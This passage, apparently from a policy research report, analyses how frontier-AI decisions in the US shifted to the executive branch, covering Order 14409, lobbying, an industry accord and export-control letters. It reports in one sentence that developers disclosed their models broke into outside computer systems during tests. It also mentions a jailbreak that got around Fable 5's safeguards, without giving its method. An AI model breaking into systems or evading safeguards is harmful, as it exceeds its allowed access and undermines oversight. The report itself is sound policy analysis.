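The count omits secret decisions, such as unpublished memoranda and confidential export-control letters. Nearly all secret decisions are executive ones, so the count probably understates the executive share. Adding five missing executive decisions would make the share 16 of 20, or 80 percent, and adding 15 would make it 26 of 30, or 87 percent.

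Informal government testing is also missing. Senator Josh Hawley, quoted in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), said the administration was already doing some informal testing of advanced models and that he wanted a law to make it regular.

Symbolic orders, by contrast, inflate the executive share. Order 14365 created a task force to sue states and put conditions on federal grants, but a president can't repeal a state law, so every state AI law still applied the next day. Order 14409 disclaims any licensing requirement, and the Congressional Research Service warns that it may leave gaps if major developers decline to take part. Each order still counts as much as the EU AI Act, which binds every company that sells a general-purpose model in the European Union.

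The count is also biased because it includes recorded votes but not congressional leaders' decisions never to hold a vote, which may matter more. It also leaves out developers' own choices. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January to improve security. No government ordered the delay, but it changed what a frontier developer built and when.

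### Legislatures that did act

The strongest evidence against the argument that AI decisions have moved comes from the states. Thirty-eight states adopted more than 100 AI laws in the first half of 2025, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count cited by Built In. Most of these laws concern uses of AI and place no duties on frontier developers, but California and New York have laws that do. California's requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. Illinois legislators also passed a frontier safety bill in 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

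*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while those that mirrored what companies already did became law. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and signed the disclosure law a year later. New York's governor had the RAISE Act rewritten to resemble California's law before signing it. Neither law lets officials stop a model's release. By contrast, a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off two models. In the United States, legislatures have set rules on disclosure, and the executive has decided who may use particular models.

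The federal government can also challenge state laws in court. After Order 14365, the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by the developer xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury. A judge, not the president, will decide that case.

The EU AI Act shows that a legislature can regulate frontier models directly, but it took more than three years, and the technology changed during that time. The European Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models, so negotiators added them after ChatGPT appeared. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and the Commission may change that figure without a new law. This fits the prediction that fast progress leads legislators to delegate technical thresholds.

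The EU AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. EU treaties leave national security to the member states, whose ministers also sit in the Council that passed the act. So European legislators regulate the commercial market, but national executives retain control over the uses of AI that most resemble those in the Pentagon's contracts.

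### What happened to the federal bills

Much of the federal fight has been over preemption, the power of a federal law to displace state laws. *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, from the legal research institute LawAI, covers the first attempt, a ten-year ban on state AI regulation that the House passed in May 2025. Senators renamed it a temporary pause, cut it to five years and tied it to broadband grants, then voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Republicans tried again that November (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but negotiators left the measure out of the compromise text of the defense bill. Within days, the president issued Executive Order 14365, a weaker tool than the statute he had failed to get.

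The next attempts offered federal rules in exchange for preemption. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have preempted state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They reworked part of it into the FRONTIER Act over seven weeks of consultation and narrowed the preemption, Capitol Releases reports. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had criticized the draft in June, endorsed the new version. Obernolte introduced the bill on July 23, with Trahan among the first cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

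The House did not take it up. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that eleven AI bills had left committee, including one with audit and incident-reporting duties like those in the FRONTIER Act. None had reached the House floor by September 17. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, doubted that Senate negotiators could even introduce a bill before the election. On November 30, Stanton still described AI legislation as largely stalled. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January lapses, and its sponsors must start again.

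Amodei's plan is further from becoming law and had no bill number by early December. CNA reported in October that Anthropic was showing lawmakers a draft bill (*Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, 2026). It would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Six weeks later, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out broader principles for legislation, including mandatory outside testing, evaluators inside each company and a waiting period before a much stronger model may help build its successor. Terry describes the reception outside Anthropic as chilly (*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, 2026).

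| Proposal | Who would gain power | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte, Trahan) | A new under secretary at the Commerce Department | No House floor vote by mid-September |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Energy Department, to test advanced models | No floor vote by mid-September |
| Lieu–Moran bill | Department of Homeland Security, to order shutdowns | Sponsors seeking support in September |
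| Thune–Klobuchar bill | Not yet public | Unreleased in September |
| Amodei's principles | Agencies or licensed testers; government power to block models | Essay of November 30 |

All four proposals with known contents would give later decisions to executive agencies or to testers those agencies license. If one passed, a count by deciding body would show still more executive decisions, even though Congress had designed the process. The legal basis for a decision therefore matters as much as the body that makes it. An agency acting under a new statute has duties that Congress chose and that a donor could have helped draft. Trahan made the same distinction when she said, according to Roll Call, that her bill would keep AI safety in the open at Commerce and out of the national security apparatus.

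### Rival explanations

**The president's general use of orders.** Executive orders carry consecutive numbers, which allows a rough check of how often each president signs them. From Order 14110 to the end of his term, Biden signed 37 orders in 448 days, or about 2.5 a month. Trump signed 263 in 498 days, from Order 14147 to Order 14409, or about 16 a month. At least nine of Trump's orders were mainly about AI, roughly 3 percent, compared with two of Biden's, roughly 5 percent. AI's share did not grow, so Trump's higher overall rate is enough to explain why he signed more orders about AI.

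The president's habits don't explain the change in what the orders do, because the same president with the same habits reversed course. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* describes a change from removing rules in 2025 to reviewing models for security risks in June 2026. Frazier links the reversal to new evidence about cyberattacks. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute had found that an attacker with little skill could use the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI to launch extensive attacks. A jump in capabilities therefore explains the change in policy better than it explains the number of orders. The order count also leaves out contracts, export letters and the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, because none of them has an order number.

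Congress was gridlocked on technology long before AI progress sped up, so four years without a federal law on frontier AI is poor evidence that the technology is moving too fast for Congress. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* points to the failures on privacy and social media, where the technology moved more slowly. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate, and LawAI calculates that in late 2025 a Republican bill needed at least seven Democratic votes to reach that number. The present delay also looks ordinary compared with LawAI's history of electricity. American homes began using electric power in the 1880s, states became its main regulators from 1907, and Congress divided authority between the states and the federal government only in 1935.

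But Congress can move quickly when its leaders want a bill and the president will sign it. The 2024 law forcing the sale of TikTok took 50 days from introduction to signature. The 2025 law on stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the dollar, took 164 days, and another law that year, against intimate images published without consent, including those made with AI, took 123. On September 16, 2026, the House passed a bill on the energy costs of data centers. The Senate then passed a bipartisan bill to speed up energy and infrastructure permits (Reed, 2026, *Bipartisan permitting bill sparks fight over costs, environmental protections*). By December 3, that bill was on its way to the president (Urban, *Nevada lawmakers split on bipartisan energy permitting bill*).

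**Party control.** Republican leaders did not want a frontier bill in 2026. Trump called warnings about AI a hoax, Speaker Mike Johnson said companies could regulate themselves, and the Senate's second-ranking Republican saw nothing ready for a vote. These positions explain the lack of a vote in September at least as well as the pace of AI does. But party control can't be the whole explanation, because Congress also passed no frontier law in 2023 and 2024, when Democrats held the Senate and the White House. A legislature can also be as hard for outsiders to follow as an agency. Senate Democrats worked on AI in those years, but Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) complain in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that much of the work took place in private.

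The next Congress will give a better test, because Democrats take over both chambers in January 2027. In a letter to the two candidates for majority leader, the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026) says the Senate is acting too slowly and asks for a plan on the first day. One candidate, Chris Van Hollen, has promised mandatory independent evaluations and a joint committee on AI, according to Giella (2026) in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*. Democrats could hold up to 56 Senate seats, in which case they would need four Republicans to end debate and, if every senator voted, 11 to override a veto. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the threat of a veto to push Congress toward lighter rules.

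If Congress sends Trump a bill within months and he vetoes it, the obstacle is the president's preferences, not slowness. A bill that dies for lack of 60 Senate votes would suggest gridlock. The strongest evidence for the timing argument would be a law that passes promptly but is already out of date when it takes effect.

### A comparison that could isolate speed

A stronger test would compare AI with other technologies over the same years. Let *E* be the share of important federal decisions that the executive makes. The effect of interest is

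*D* = (*E*<sub>AI, late</sub> − *E*<sub>AI, early</sub>) − (*E*<sub>other, late</sub> − *E*<sub>other, early</sub>)

Suppose, using invented figures, that the executive share rises from 60 to 85 percent in AI and from 50 to 70 percent in other technologies. *D* is then 25 minus 20, or 5 percentage points. The other 20 points of the rise in AI come from causes that affect all technology policy, such as a president who favors executive orders or a divided Congress. The method assumes that these causes change both shares by the same amount.

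Frontier AI changes faster than most technologies and is also treated more as a security issue. The same presidents and Congresses have dealt with digital currencies and online privacy, but these raise fewer security concerns, so comparing AI with them would mix the effect of speed with that of securitization. Drones, satellites and nuclear technology are also security issues but change more slowly, so comparing AI with them better isolates the effect of speed. Counting statutes alone can also mislead about who made a decision. Congress passed the TikTok law quickly, but Trump then repeatedly postponed its enforcement by executive order, so a count that included only the signed law would have attributed the decision to Congress.

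Comparing issues within AI holds even more factors constant. Congress legislated on AI-made intimate images in 2025, and in January 2026 the Senate passed a bill letting victims sue, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). Congress passed nothing on frontier models in the same two years. The president and party leaders were the same for both issues, so they can explain the difference only if they treated the issues differently, which Republican leaders openly did. Voters also understand a fake nude image or a higher power bill more easily than a dangerous model, and no large industry defends the images.

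The early period is a problem for any version of this test because the executive made every federal decision in the table before 2025. *E* for frontier AI therefore starts at 100 percent, and *D* can be positive only if the share elsewhere falls. Researchers could avoid this by measuring how long decisions take, or how often the government acts against a named product, in the six months before and after each large jump in capabilities. One such jump came in the spring of 2026, and three of the executive decisions in the table came in the first two weeks of June. One cluster cannot rule out coincidence, particularly when the officials responsible had all been working on the same problem.

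## Reaching an executive order before it is signed

Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026, is the best-documented case of outsiders trying to change an AI order before a president signs it. A draft leaked in May, the final text is public, and many of the people involved talked to reporters, so it is possible to compare what the objectors asked for with what they got. The draft and final text are better evidence than the accounts of who called whom, which come mostly from anonymous officials, some of whom had just been overruled.

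### Who wrote the draft and who saw it

Work on the order followed Anthropic's announcement in April of Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. O'Brien (2026) reports in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell summoned the heads of Wall Street banks to warn them about the model. Officials from several departments then spent weeks negotiating the order's text. The Commerce Department wanted to keep leading the testing of models, while the intelligence agencies wanted that role themselves, according to Kahn (2026) in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*.

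An early version of the order would have required companies to share advanced models with the government before launch, according to Engadget's *Trump postpones AI oversight executive order*. In mid-May Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, suggested licensing models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked him on social media. By the third week of May the drafters had made the whole scheme voluntary. *Silicon override* (2026), a Washington Post account, describes extensive input from technology executives during those weeks. If that input led the drafters to make the scheme voluntary, the industry won its largest concession before most outsiders knew there was a draft.

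The draft also resembled a proposal from outside government by Kevin Frazier and Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, for a period in which officials could "kick the tires" of a new model before release. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) notes the similarity but does not claim that the drafters took the idea from that proposal. An article costs far less than a lobbying campaign, so even a small chance of shaping the draft would make one worth funding.

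David Sacks, a venture capitalist, had stepped down as the White House's AI adviser in late March but still advised Trump informally. In the week of the planned signing, three officials who had worked on the order briefed him: Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director; Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; and Will Scharf, the White House staff secretary. Sacks did not oppose the order at that point, but he asked for a shorter review period. Companies began receiving details on the night of Tuesday, May 19 (Wendler, Nickel and colleagues, 2026, *Trump's big AI order could land as soon as Thursday*). On Wednesday the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a ceremony the next afternoon.

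People who wanted stricter rules had to work from press reports. More than 60 conservatives, including Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, signed an open letter that week asking Trump to require testing and approval of powerful models. The group Humans First organized the letter. None of the press accounts lists an independent safety organization among the parties that officials briefed.

### The cancellation

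Sacks began to raise concerns on Wednesday night, and on Thursday morning he called Trump without telling the staff who had written the order. A White House official quoted in *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026) says this call derailed the order. The White House canceled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already on their way to Washington.

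Sacks told Trump that companies were already cooperating and that federal reviews would slow them down and help China catch up. He also argued that a voluntary system might become compulsory in practice, that a later administration could abuse it, and that it would delay small updates to existing models. The drafters replied that 90 days was a maximum, that minor updates would not have to wait, and that the order would not bind future presidents. The last point was correct but did not address the worry about abuse, since a later president could still take over a testing system that was already running.

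Accounts differ on when Elon Musk, who runs xAI, and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, spoke with Trump. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* places their conversations, like those with Sacks, between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. One of the Washington Post's sources says they spoke on Thursday afternoon, and that Trump then told his staff the order could not go forward. Musk denied any part in the decision. PYMNTS's *Trump Puts Planned AI Order on Hold* (2026) quotes his statement that Trump spoke to him only after declining to sign, and that he still did not know what was in the order. Trump announced the postponement to reporters on Thursday morning, so if the calls came that afternoon, they can't have caused it, though they may have persuaded him not to reschedule quickly. Sacks's call is the only one that every account places early enough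 to have caused the postponement.

Semafor reported that the objectors succeeded by appealing to officials at the National Economic Council and staff in the vice president's office who wanted AI to advance as fast as possible. The council was divided, since its director had proposed licensing a week earlier.

Four people told Cai and colleagues that the guest list also contributed to the delay, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, given such short notice, all planned to send lower-ranking executives. Trump may have needed little persuading, since one of Axios's sources said the president's dislike of regulation was the main reason.

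### What changed between the drafts

Trump discussed the order again with Sacks and White House staff on Monday, June 1, and signed it the next day without a ceremony. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* prints the May draft in full, and the signed version is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

| Provision | May draft | Signed order |
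|---|---|---|
| Government access before a developer releases a model to other trusted partners | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Commerce Department's role | Drafters consult the director of its standards institute | Drafters consult the commerce secretary, through that director |
| Who decides which models the order covers | Director of the National Security Agency | Same |
| Whether developers must take part | No | No |
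| Clause on mandatory licensing | The section does not authorize it | Same words |

The only other changes are minor edits to the wording. Industry officials had asked for 14 days instead of 90. They got 30, which is 60 of the 76 days they wanted to remove. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the best models' time horizon grows by about 77 percent in 90 days but only about 21 percent in 30. A developer that waited the full 90 days could therefore fall well behind a rival that did not take part.

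Sacks may have received too much credit for the rest. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) cites a source who said that Sacks had secured the voluntary framework as well as the shorter window, and that he and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, had pushed for the clause on licensing. But the framework and the clause were already in the draft that Trump refused to sign. Sacks and Baasch may have secured them earlier, but Sacks's call on May 21 did not. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance who now works for a lobbying firm, concludes in BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that Sacks won a delay but lost the larger fight, because Trump signed practically the same document.

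The licensing clause is also narrow, because it only prevents anyone from reading that section of the order as authority for mandatory licensing. The government can still use other laws, and a later section preserves agencies' existing powers. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export-control law to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. Companies that had worked to keep the order voluntary could still be compelled under such laws.

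### What the episode shows about money

Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg are all very rich, and *Silicon override* describes Musk, Sacks and the major AI companies as key political donors. But there was also plenty of money on the other side, so their wealth and donations are not enough to show that money killed the May draft.

| Who | Position on the May draft | Reported contact that week | Result by June 2 |
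|---|---|---|---|
| Sacks | Accepted it, then objected | Briefing by staff; calls to Trump | Twelve-day delay, shorter window |
| Zuckerberg | Objected, by several reports | Call with Trump, timing disputed | Same |
| Musk | Objected, by several reports; denies it | Call with Trump, timing disputed | Same |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | In favor | Briefings by staff | Order signed, with a shorter window |
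| Bannon and his co-signers | Wanted mandatory testing | Open letter | No mandatory testing |

OpenAI and Anthropic are among the most valuable private companies in the world, and both supported the draft, but Trump did not sign it on May 21. He signed it twelve days later, although its opponents were also wealthy, so wealth alone can't explain either decision.

Personal access explains the delay much better. Sacks could reach the president directly and at the last moment, when the staff had no time to prepare a reply. Fundraising had helped him gain that access. In June 2024 he hosted a San Francisco fundraiser for Trump that reportedly brought in about $12 million, and he then spent more than a year working in the White House. The relationship that began with the fundraiser took almost two years to affect this order, so a donor starting in May 2026 could not have bought the same influence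 with any amount of money.

Allies on the staff mattered on both sides. Staff in the vice president's office and the economic council conveyed the industry's objections, while a faction that reportedly included Bessent took the risks seriously and wanted the order signed, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein. The officials who wrote the order had a setback one morning but kept nearly all of their text. They also had an advantage over the callers because they would still be working on the order the following week.

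Trump's own views made Sacks's task easy. Trump had revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, and on May 21 he repeated Sacks's argument about China almost word for word. A safety donor with the same access who asked for a longer review would probably have achieved less, because it takes much more influence to persuade a president to act against his instincts than to follow them.

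How far the calls reached depends on which decision one counts. Suppose, using invented figures, that Trump had a 30 percent chance of postponing the ceremony without the calls and a 90 percent chance with them. Their reach over the postponement was then 60 percentage points. But if he was about 80 percent likely to sign some voluntary order by the end of summer with or without the calls, they had almost no reach over whether he signed one. The lasting effect was on the length of the review window, and no company is reported to have opposed the change the objectors wanted there.

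Public opinion had no visible effect on the cancellation. In a poll of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that favors regulation, 79 percent wanted the government to test models before release and 87 percent wanted it to have the power to block dangerous ones. The institute published the poll on May 22, a day too late to influence Trump's decision, although earlier polls had shown similar views. Public pressure may have helped revive the order in June, but nobody involved has said so, and the evidence of new cyber risks would have given the White House a reason to revive it anyway.

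### Gifts to presidential committees

The committee that paid for Trump's second inauguration raised about $239 million, a record. According to its filing with the Federal Election Commission, Meta, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia gave $1 million each, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave $1 million of his own money. Federal law does not limit the size of these gifts, and it lets companies make them directly from their revenue, which they cannot do for candidates.

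Other payments went toward Trump's presidential library and a new White House ballroom. In January 2025, Meta agreed to pay $25 million, including $22 million for the library, to settle a lawsuit over its suspension of Trump's accounts. YouTube, which Google owns, settled a similar case that September for $24.5 million, with $22 million going toward the ballroom. The White House's October 2025 list of ballroom donors also includes Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Palantir, mostly without amounts. Because the settlements ended lawsuits, nobody can say how much of that money was meant to win goodwill.

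The size of these gifts doesn't explain whose wishes Trump followed in May 2026. Meta and Altman each gave $1 million to the inauguration, about 16 months before Zuckerberg reportedly objected to the draft order and OpenAI supported it. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a super PAC that supports Trump, yet Trump postponed the order that OpenAI wanted. Musk spent over $250 million on the 2024 election and still fell out with Trump in public a few months after the inauguration.

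Gifts might instead get a company a hearing without deciding the outcome. That is harder to test, because the leaders of the largest AI companies would probably get a hearing without giving anything. The Daily Record's *Trump delays executive order on AI oversight hours before planned signing* (2026) mentions that the White House invited Amodei to the May ceremony while Anthropic was in a legal fight with the Pentagon. A convincing test would need to compare givers and non-givers of similar size and importance, with their requests recorded before the gifts.

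### The September accord

The same executives had much more influence over the government's next public step, a voluntary agreement. Over the summer, several developers disclosed that their models had broken into outside computer systems during tests, and some company leaders called for slower development. Trump responded with the agreement. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces it to Zuckerberg, who began thinking about it at the September 24 state dinner for Chinese president Xi Jinping. Musk, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD sat at Trump's table that night, according to *Inside Trump's Xi dinner* (The News International, 2026).

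Five days later, Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson hosted a lunch on AI at the White House. The guest list in Isenstadt and Curi (2026), *Full list of attendees at White House AI lunch*, has 19 executives and investors and 10 officials besides the hosts. The officials included Bessent, Vance, Wiles and the director of national intelligence. The list has no university researchers, independent evaluators or people from advocacy groups. Huang and Musk sat on either side of Trump, who told reporters afterwards that the executives wanted companies to regulate themselves, according to Stanciuc (2026), *After AI lunch, Trump backs self-regulation and plans to rename AI*.

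Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence the same day. The executives were Zuckerberg, Musk, Huang, Brockman, Amodei and Sundar Pichai of Google. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes what companies that train and deploy frontier models promised to set up:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, covering cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and that keep models from breaking into other systems;
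- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and gets problems fixed;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes the same check;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it morally binding and the text allows that laws or regulations may eventually make sense. Each company finds its own auditor, since the wording quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) asks it to "partner with" one. Deutscher's *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (2026) notes that the signatories had already adopted several of these practices. The outside audits and board committees could still be a real change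 for a company that lacked them, and they give journalists and shareholders something specific to ask about.

Amodei's experience that day shows how little direct access to the president can achieve. According to Stanciuc, Amodei raised safety concerns during the talks and then signed the accord. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only a start, while Sacks presented it as companies accepting responsibility for safety. Trump already opposed new rules, most of the other guests had reason to agree with him, and the accord contained no rule that Amodei could later ask a court or agency to enforce. Safety donors usually have less access than the head of a leading developer, so they have little reason to expect a meeting with the president to achieve more.

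### Why a phone call may leave no record

Outsiders know about the calls of May 2026 because people talked to reporters. US lobbying law would probably not have revealed them.

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, lobbying contacts include communications with a covered official, on behalf of a client, about adopting or modifying an executive order. Covered officials include the president, the vice president, everyone who works in the Executive Office of the President, and the most senior political appointees in the agencies. A company with its own lobbyists must register if it spends more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. It then files quarterly reports that give its total lobbying spending, the issues it lobbied on, the names of its lobbyists, and the agencies and houses of Congress they contacted.

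The gap comes from the definition of a lobbyist. An employee counts as one only after making more than one lobbying contact and spending at least 20 percent of their working time for that employer on lobbying over three months. A chief executive who works 60 hours a week would have to spend about 156 hours on lobbying in a quarter. A ten-minute call to the president is far below that threshold, so the executive's name does not appear in the company's lobbying report. The report need not list the White House either, unless one of the company's registered lobbyists also contacted it. The company should include the cost of the call in its lobbying total, but companies round that total to the nearest $10,000. People who speak only for themselves, not for a client or employer, have nothing to report.

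Gifts are easier to trace than calls. Inaugural committees must name anyone who gives $200 or more. Registered companies and lobbyists must also file reports twice a year disclosing their own gifts to inaugural committees and presidential library foundations. But library foundations have no general duty to publish their donors' names, so a gift from an executive who isn't a registered lobbyist can stay private.

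As a result, disclosed lobbying totals are a poor guide to influence over executive orders. They include the salaries of people who may have had little to do with the outcome, and they omit the contact that, by most accounts, mattered most on May 21. A safety donor who uses them to estimate the price of influence will guess too high or too low.

### What research finds about access and lobbying

A single episode can't show whether access usually pays. Jeffrey Brown and Jiekun Huang studied a much larger number of meetings in *All the President's Friends* (2020). They used the Obama White House's visitor logs from 2009 to 2015 to find more than 2,000 meetings between executives of large listed companies and federal officials, and then looked at share prices. Their measure is the abnormal return, which is a share's actual return minus the return one would expect from the movement of the market:

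*AR<sub>it</sub>* = *R<sub>it</sub>* − E[*R<sub>it</sub>*]

The total gain over about 50 trading days around each meeting averaged roughly 0.9 percent, or $900 million for a company worth $100 billion. The companies also received more government contracts afterwards and had more favorable regulatory news.

Executives choose when to visit, and they may visit when their companies are about to do well anyway, so Brown and Huang also used the 2016 election, which unexpectedly made connections to Democratic officials less valuable. In the three days after the result, shares in companies with access to the Obama administration returned about 0.8 percentage points less than shares in similar companies without it. This is better evidence that investors value access, although companies close to Obama's officials may also have been hurt by Trump's expected policies. The study is weaker evidence of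 what a safety donor could achieve, because a contract or favorable ruling for one company is a narrower request than a rule for a whole industry, and share prices reflect only what is good for shareholders. Visitor logs also omit phone calls, and Trump ended their routine publication in 2017.

*Influence and the Administrative Process* (2015), by Simon Haeder and Susan Webb Yackee, examines lobbying at a stage closer to drafting. Before an agency issues an important regulation, a unit of the president's budget office reviews it, and outside groups can ask to meet the reviewers. Haeder and Yackee studied more than 1,500 regulations and used plagiarism-detection software to measure how much the text of some of them changed during the review. Regulations were more likely to change when groups had lobbied the budget office, and more likely still when the groups agreed with one another.

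The May draft fits that pattern fairly well. Companies disagreed about whether Trump should sign it, and he eventually did. Several of them wanted a shorter window, nobody is known to have defended 90 days, and the window was the main change. However, one case proves little, and controversial regulations attract both lobbying and revision, so lobbying may not explain all of the association. Executive orders also lack the records that made the study possible, because the budget office's published list of meetings on regulations has no equivalent for orders, and outsiders have a draft to compare only if one leaks.

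*Ex Post Lobbying* (Hye Young You, 2017) found that a substantial share of the lobbying on federal laws took place after they passed. The finding comes from federal lobbying reports, which name the bills that lobbyists worked on. The paper's explanation is that firms in an industry share the benefits of a favorable law, so before passage each has a reason to leave the lobbying to others. After passage, agencies decide details that can favor one firm, so that firm has a reason to lobby alone.

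Order 14409 left agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework and a classified test for the models it covers. On August 4, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies met officials in Washington to review a draft of the framework, according to Forlini (2026), in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The White House planned to share the details only with companies that might take part. For a safety donor, this stage was even harder to reach than the order itself, since there was no leaked text to criticize and no signing date to organize around. Only the agency staff who wrote the details and the companies at the meeting could still influence them. A donor could lawfully have paid for technical work that either group might use, but would have needed established relationships with them before August.

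## Reaching export-control decisions

Companies had weeks to influence Executive Order 14409 before Trump signed it on June 2, 2026. Ten days later, the Commerce Department restricted two AI models by letter, about a day after the Treasury secretary heard of the flaw that prompted the restrictions. People outside the government had almost no time to influence that decision, though the developer got it reversed within three weeks.

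### The legal power

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, normally acts by changing published regulations, but it can skip that step by issuing an "is informed" letter.

The June letter to Anthropic relied on two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A section of the Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation under the act lets BIS require a license when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The letter nevertheless covered foreign nationals of every country.

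The bureau's past advice adds to the doubt over whether using a model online is an export. BIS told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to give the bureau power over remote access, which would hardly be necessary if the bureau already had it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, still finds the department's position plausible, because a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they help someone build a cyberweapon. But the Harvard Law Review points out that the letter restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular answers.

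A company that receives such a letter has few quick remedies. It can appeal to the under secretary who runs BIS, but the restriction normally stays in force during the appeal. It can apply for a license, which may take 90 days. It can also sue, but the 2018 act exempts these decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies usually use to challenge agencies, so it would have to argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

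The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary license applications, but Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that letters do not need their approval, according to S&P Global (2026). A company therefore can't count on an ally in one of those departments to delay a letter.

### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. Both were built on the same model, a successor to the Mythos model that had alarmed officials in April. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to vetted organizations, for defending their systems.

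A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had informed the government about the launch several times and heard no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Some officials were already worried, however. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before the launch, according to a Washington Post report described in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). The government had approved a list of 111 organizations that could use an earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China.

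Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got around its safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic about it, and on Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Bessent.

On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At about 1 p.m. they gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Amodei argued that the jailbreak was narrow, and Bessent told him he was making a bad decision, according to a Politico report cited in Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It mentioned the risk of use by foreign military intelligence but did not explain the source of that risk. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had received only verbal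 evidence of a jailbreak. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

Amodei called officials over the weekend, and senior technical staff flew to Washington. They met Commerce officials on Monday, June 15, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts say no developer can provide. On Thursday, June 18, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal.

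On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of trusted organizations and to its own foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed offline. On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

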